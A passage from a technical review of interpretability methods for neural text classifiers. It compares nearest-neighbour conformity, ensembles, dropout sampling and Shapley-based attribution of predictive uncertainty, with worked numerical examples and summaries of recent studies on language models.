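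The shorter list of highlighted words is also hard to interpret. With 300 neighbours, conformity can change only in steps of 1/300, or 0.0033, so many deletions will not change it, whereas confidence nearly always changes a little. Suppose a review has a confidence of 0.9997, and deleting one word lowers it by 0.0003, deleting another lowers it by 0.0001, and no other deletion lowers it. After division by the total, these scores become 0.75 and 0.25, so both words are highlighted. Conformity would probably give both words zero. Rounding the confidence scores might therefore remove some of the same highlights.

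Conformity also misses redundant evidence, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If a review praises a film in four different ways, deleting one still leaves the network's representation among the positive examples, and sometimes no word gets a significant score. Softmax confidence has a similar problem near certainty, but researchers can use the difference between logits instead. Conformity has no such alternative, because the count can't rise any further once all 300 neighbours agree.

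The SNLI result is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on which words people find sensible. Models given only the second sentence of each pair do much better than guessing, so the artefacts are useful to a model. Still, a word that predicts the label across the dataset may not be what determined a particular prediction. A more direct test would replace the artefact with another word, or plant a known shortcut in the training data and check which method finds it.

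The method also changes the system that the scores explain. On film reviews, the LSTM had an accuracy of 86.7% with softmax and 86.6% with neighbours, but two classifiers with these accuracies could disagree on as many as 26.7% of reviews. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) proposes measuring agreement directly, as the share of test inputs for which the nearest neighbour's label at each layer matches the network's prediction. Even complete agreement on whole reviews would not guarantee agreement on the reviews with a word removed that leave-one-out relies on.

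Developers could remove the mismatch by also using the neighbour classifier for the predictions, but they would have to store and search every layer's output for the whole training set. Wallace and colleagues tried calibrating conformity, but like temperature scaling, it did not improve the heatmaps.

Later work has often used nearest neighbours for purposes other than scoring individual words. For example, *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) retrieves the training examples closest to an input (sometimes one the model got wrong) to expose misleading patterns in the data.

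### Several networks, or one network many times

An ensemble compares the predictions of several separately trained networks, while dropout sampling compares predictions from many runs of one network with different units randomly switched off. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) explains how either method can separate epistemic uncertainty, represented by disagreement between the predictions, from aleatoric uncertainty, represented by the uncertainty within each prediction.

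For a task with two classes, let p_m be the probability that network m gives to "positive" and let p̄ be the average. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of p_m

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Two reviews can have the same average probability for different reasons:

| Probabilities from four networks | Average | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
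|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

In principle, this split could help show whether confidence fell because information was missing or because the shortened sentence was unfamiliar. If deleting "superb" gave the result in the first row, the networks would all give uncertain predictions because the remaining words leave the sentiment unclear. If it gave the result in the second row, their predictions would differ because training had not determined how they should respond to a sentence with a word missing.

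This works only if disagreement reliably rises on unfamiliar inputs, and Grefsrud and colleagues found no consistent rise with either method. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) questions dropout sampling after testing it on inputs that fall in gaps in the training data or outside its range. The results of dropout sampling also depend on settings such as the share of units switched off.

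Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, compared dropout sampling with plain softmax on five datasets of reviews, news articles and Wikipedia text. They used 50 samples per text and, to save time, applied dropout only near the end of the network. The two methods' expected calibration error (ECE) differed by less than one percentage point on every dataset. On news articles, softmax was also at least as good at picking out the texts that the network got wrong. Discarding the 40% of articles with the least certain predictions raised the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error, from 0.86 to 0.97 with softmax and to 0.95 with averaged dropout probabilities.

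Dropout sampling took at least ten times as long as softmax, but it did better when random noise was added to the numerical representations of the news articles, which made softmax highly overconfident. This result is relevant to importance scores because deleting words also produces unusual inputs, although adding noise is different from removing a word. Applying dropout throughout the network might also have given better results.

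Leave-one-out needs even more computation. A 20-word review takes 21 model runs with softmax, and 1,050 with 50 full dropout samples of each version. Sampling also adds noise to the scores. If the probability of "positive" varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two averages of 50 independent samples has a standard error of 0.02. An importance score of 0.02 would then be indistinguishable from zero.

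An ensemble, like the neighbour classifier, is a different system from the single network it replaces. *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) suggests a way to avoid replacing the network. It keeps one network to make and explain predictions, and trains others only to measure epistemic uncertainty. The measure is the average divergence of their predictions from the main network's. It applies to predictions made from a subset of the features, so it could be used for removal-based explanations.

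*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) explains ensembles that run one model on many random subsets of the features and combine the predicted labels. A feature's importance is roughly the chance that a random subset both contains the feature and leads the model to predict the ensemble's final label. The score is therefore based on predicted labels rather than confidence, and the system already runs on incomplete inputs in normal use.

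### Which features make a model uncertain?

Attributing uncertainty to features is a different task from attributing a prediction to them. For example, a very large house may get a high price estimate because of its size. Its size may also make the estimate uncertain, because the training data contained few houses that large. Other features may strongly affect a prediction without adding any uncertainty.

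Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, developed a method for ensembles. They explain each network's output separately and then measure how much the explanations differ. Suppose four networks score a review, and the contributions of three words add up to each network's output:

| Network | "superb" | "workmanlike" | "plot" | Output |
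|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Variance | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

"Superb" contributes most to the average output but nothing to the uncertainty, because its contribution is the same in all four networks. "Workmanlike" contributes nothing on average but is the main source of the differences between the networks. The variances of the words' contributions add up to 5, but the output's variance is only 1, because the networks' differences over "plot" partly cancel their differences over "workmanlike". The covariance between these two words' contributions is −2 and counts twice, so the output's variance is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1.

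Bley and colleagues offer two ways to reduce this to one score per word. One keeps only the variances, which can never be negative, and the other divides each interaction equally between the two words. The second gives "workmanlike" a score of 2 and "plot" a score of −1, so "plot" reduces the overall disagreement.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, tested the variances-only version with eight measures of quality. They combined dropout sampling, and a variant that switches off individual connections, with several explanation methods. They used the MNIST digits and a table of wines with 11 features.

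On the wine data, LIME and SHAP gave almost unrepeatable results. When Schiller and colleagues repeated the calculation for the same wine with different random seeds, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.12 for LIME and 0.01 for SHAP, compared with at least 0.96 for gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation. They had expected this, because LIME and the sampled version of SHAP vary from run to run even for a fixed network, and the method counts that variation as disagreement between networks. The result shows that these explainers don't suit this method, but we can't conclude much from it about their usual importance scores.

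Schiller and colleagues also moved one feature at a time four standard deviations from its average and checked whether its uncertainty rank rose, using

rank improvement = (old rank − new rank) / old rank

The average was about 0.7 for the gradient methods, equivalent to a feature moving from tenth place to third. It was −0.5 for SHAP and −2.0 for LIME. On MNIST, where the colours of small patches were inverted, the average was negative for every method, between −0.14 and −0.44.

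A negative average is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the measure gives more weight to falls in rank than to rises. A feature that falls from first to sixth scores −5, while one that rises from sixth to first scores 0.83. With 11 features, random rankings would average about −0.65. The MNIST averages could therefore come from a few large falls, but they are still no evidence that the method reliably finds the disturbed patches.

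Other methods define uncertainty differently. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) estimates uncertainty from how badly each feature of a patient's record can be reconstructed, so the errors for individual features also explain the estimate. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) points out that Shapley methods have divided entropy, variance, prediction error and the width of prediction intervals among features, and that each choice explains a different aspect of uncertainty. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, there is still no principled framework for carrying a model's uncertainty over into its importance scores.

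### Uncertainty scores for language models

Some new measures share the faults of softmax confidence. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that can give probability to a set of answers without dividing it among them. If a model gives 0.1 to answer B, 0.1 to answer C and 0.8 to "B or C", the probability of C lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The width of this range, 0.8, is meant to represent epistemic uncertainty.

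They used a gradient method to score how much each token in 100 medical exam questions contributed to the width for two language models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-2-7B. Replacing the highest-scoring token's numerical representation with zeros changed the width more than doing the same to random tokens, by an average of 0.038 for SmolLM3 and 0.045 for Llama. The method therefore finds tokens that affect the width. But the width was worse than the ordinary answer probability at identifying wrong answers, with an AUROC of 63.4% against 68.0% for SmolLM3 and 59.8% against 67.1% for Llama.

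The width for one answer can also change when only the evidence for another answer changes, as a softmax probability can. The model's raw scores for sets of answers usually add up to more than one, so the classifier rescales them. If the raw scores are 0.6 for "B or C" and 0.6 for A, the width for C is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. If the score for A rises to 0.9, the width for C falls to 0.6/1.5, or 0.4. Achara and colleagues found that the classifier rescaled the scores on at least 95.8% of test questions.

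Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, look for phrases that make a question ambiguous. They add a statement that clarifies a phrase, rather than deleting the phrase, and measure how much the model's answers then vary in meaning. This method doesn't use softmax confidence, and it avoids the broken sentences that deletion can leave.

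Measuring uncertainty with entropy does not solve leave-one-out's problem with interactions. One of their examples describes a man in a suit walking into a bank and asks whether he went to make a deposit. Suppose the man is equally likely to be a customer or a robber, the bank is equally likely to be a financial institution or a riverbank, and the answer is yes only for a customer at a financial institution. The uncertainty about the answer is then 0.81 bits. Leave-one-out measures the effect of clarifying each phrase when the other is already clear. This gives each phrase 0.50 bits, for a total of 1.00, which is too high. Shapley values average over both orders and give each phrase 0.41 bits, which adds up to 0.81 apart from rounding.

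Lee and colleagues tested whether the total score separates ambiguous inputs from clear ones. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, the AUROC was 50.4% for leave-one-out and 65.8% for the Shapley version. On AmbiEnt, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 49.0% and 77.7%. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between phrases, but overcounting of the size in this example would not by itself explain why leave-one-out did no better than guessing.

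In another experiment, a language model played a user who rewrites ambiguous questions. When given the scores for individual phrases, it changed 5.5 words on average, and the entropy of the answers fell by 0.039. When given a single score for the whole question from an earlier method, it changed 6.8 words, and the entropy rose by 0.063.

In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) had language models explain their uncertainty in words. Their method finds passages that agree or conflict and directs the model to discuss them, but it still measures uncertainty as the entropy of the softmax probabilities. To test the explanations, they inserted random words into the input and checked whether the explanations tended to mention the words that changed this entropy most. The correlation was never above 0.102. With an ordinary prompt it was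 negative in every test, meaning that the explanations mentioned influential words less often than words that had little effect.
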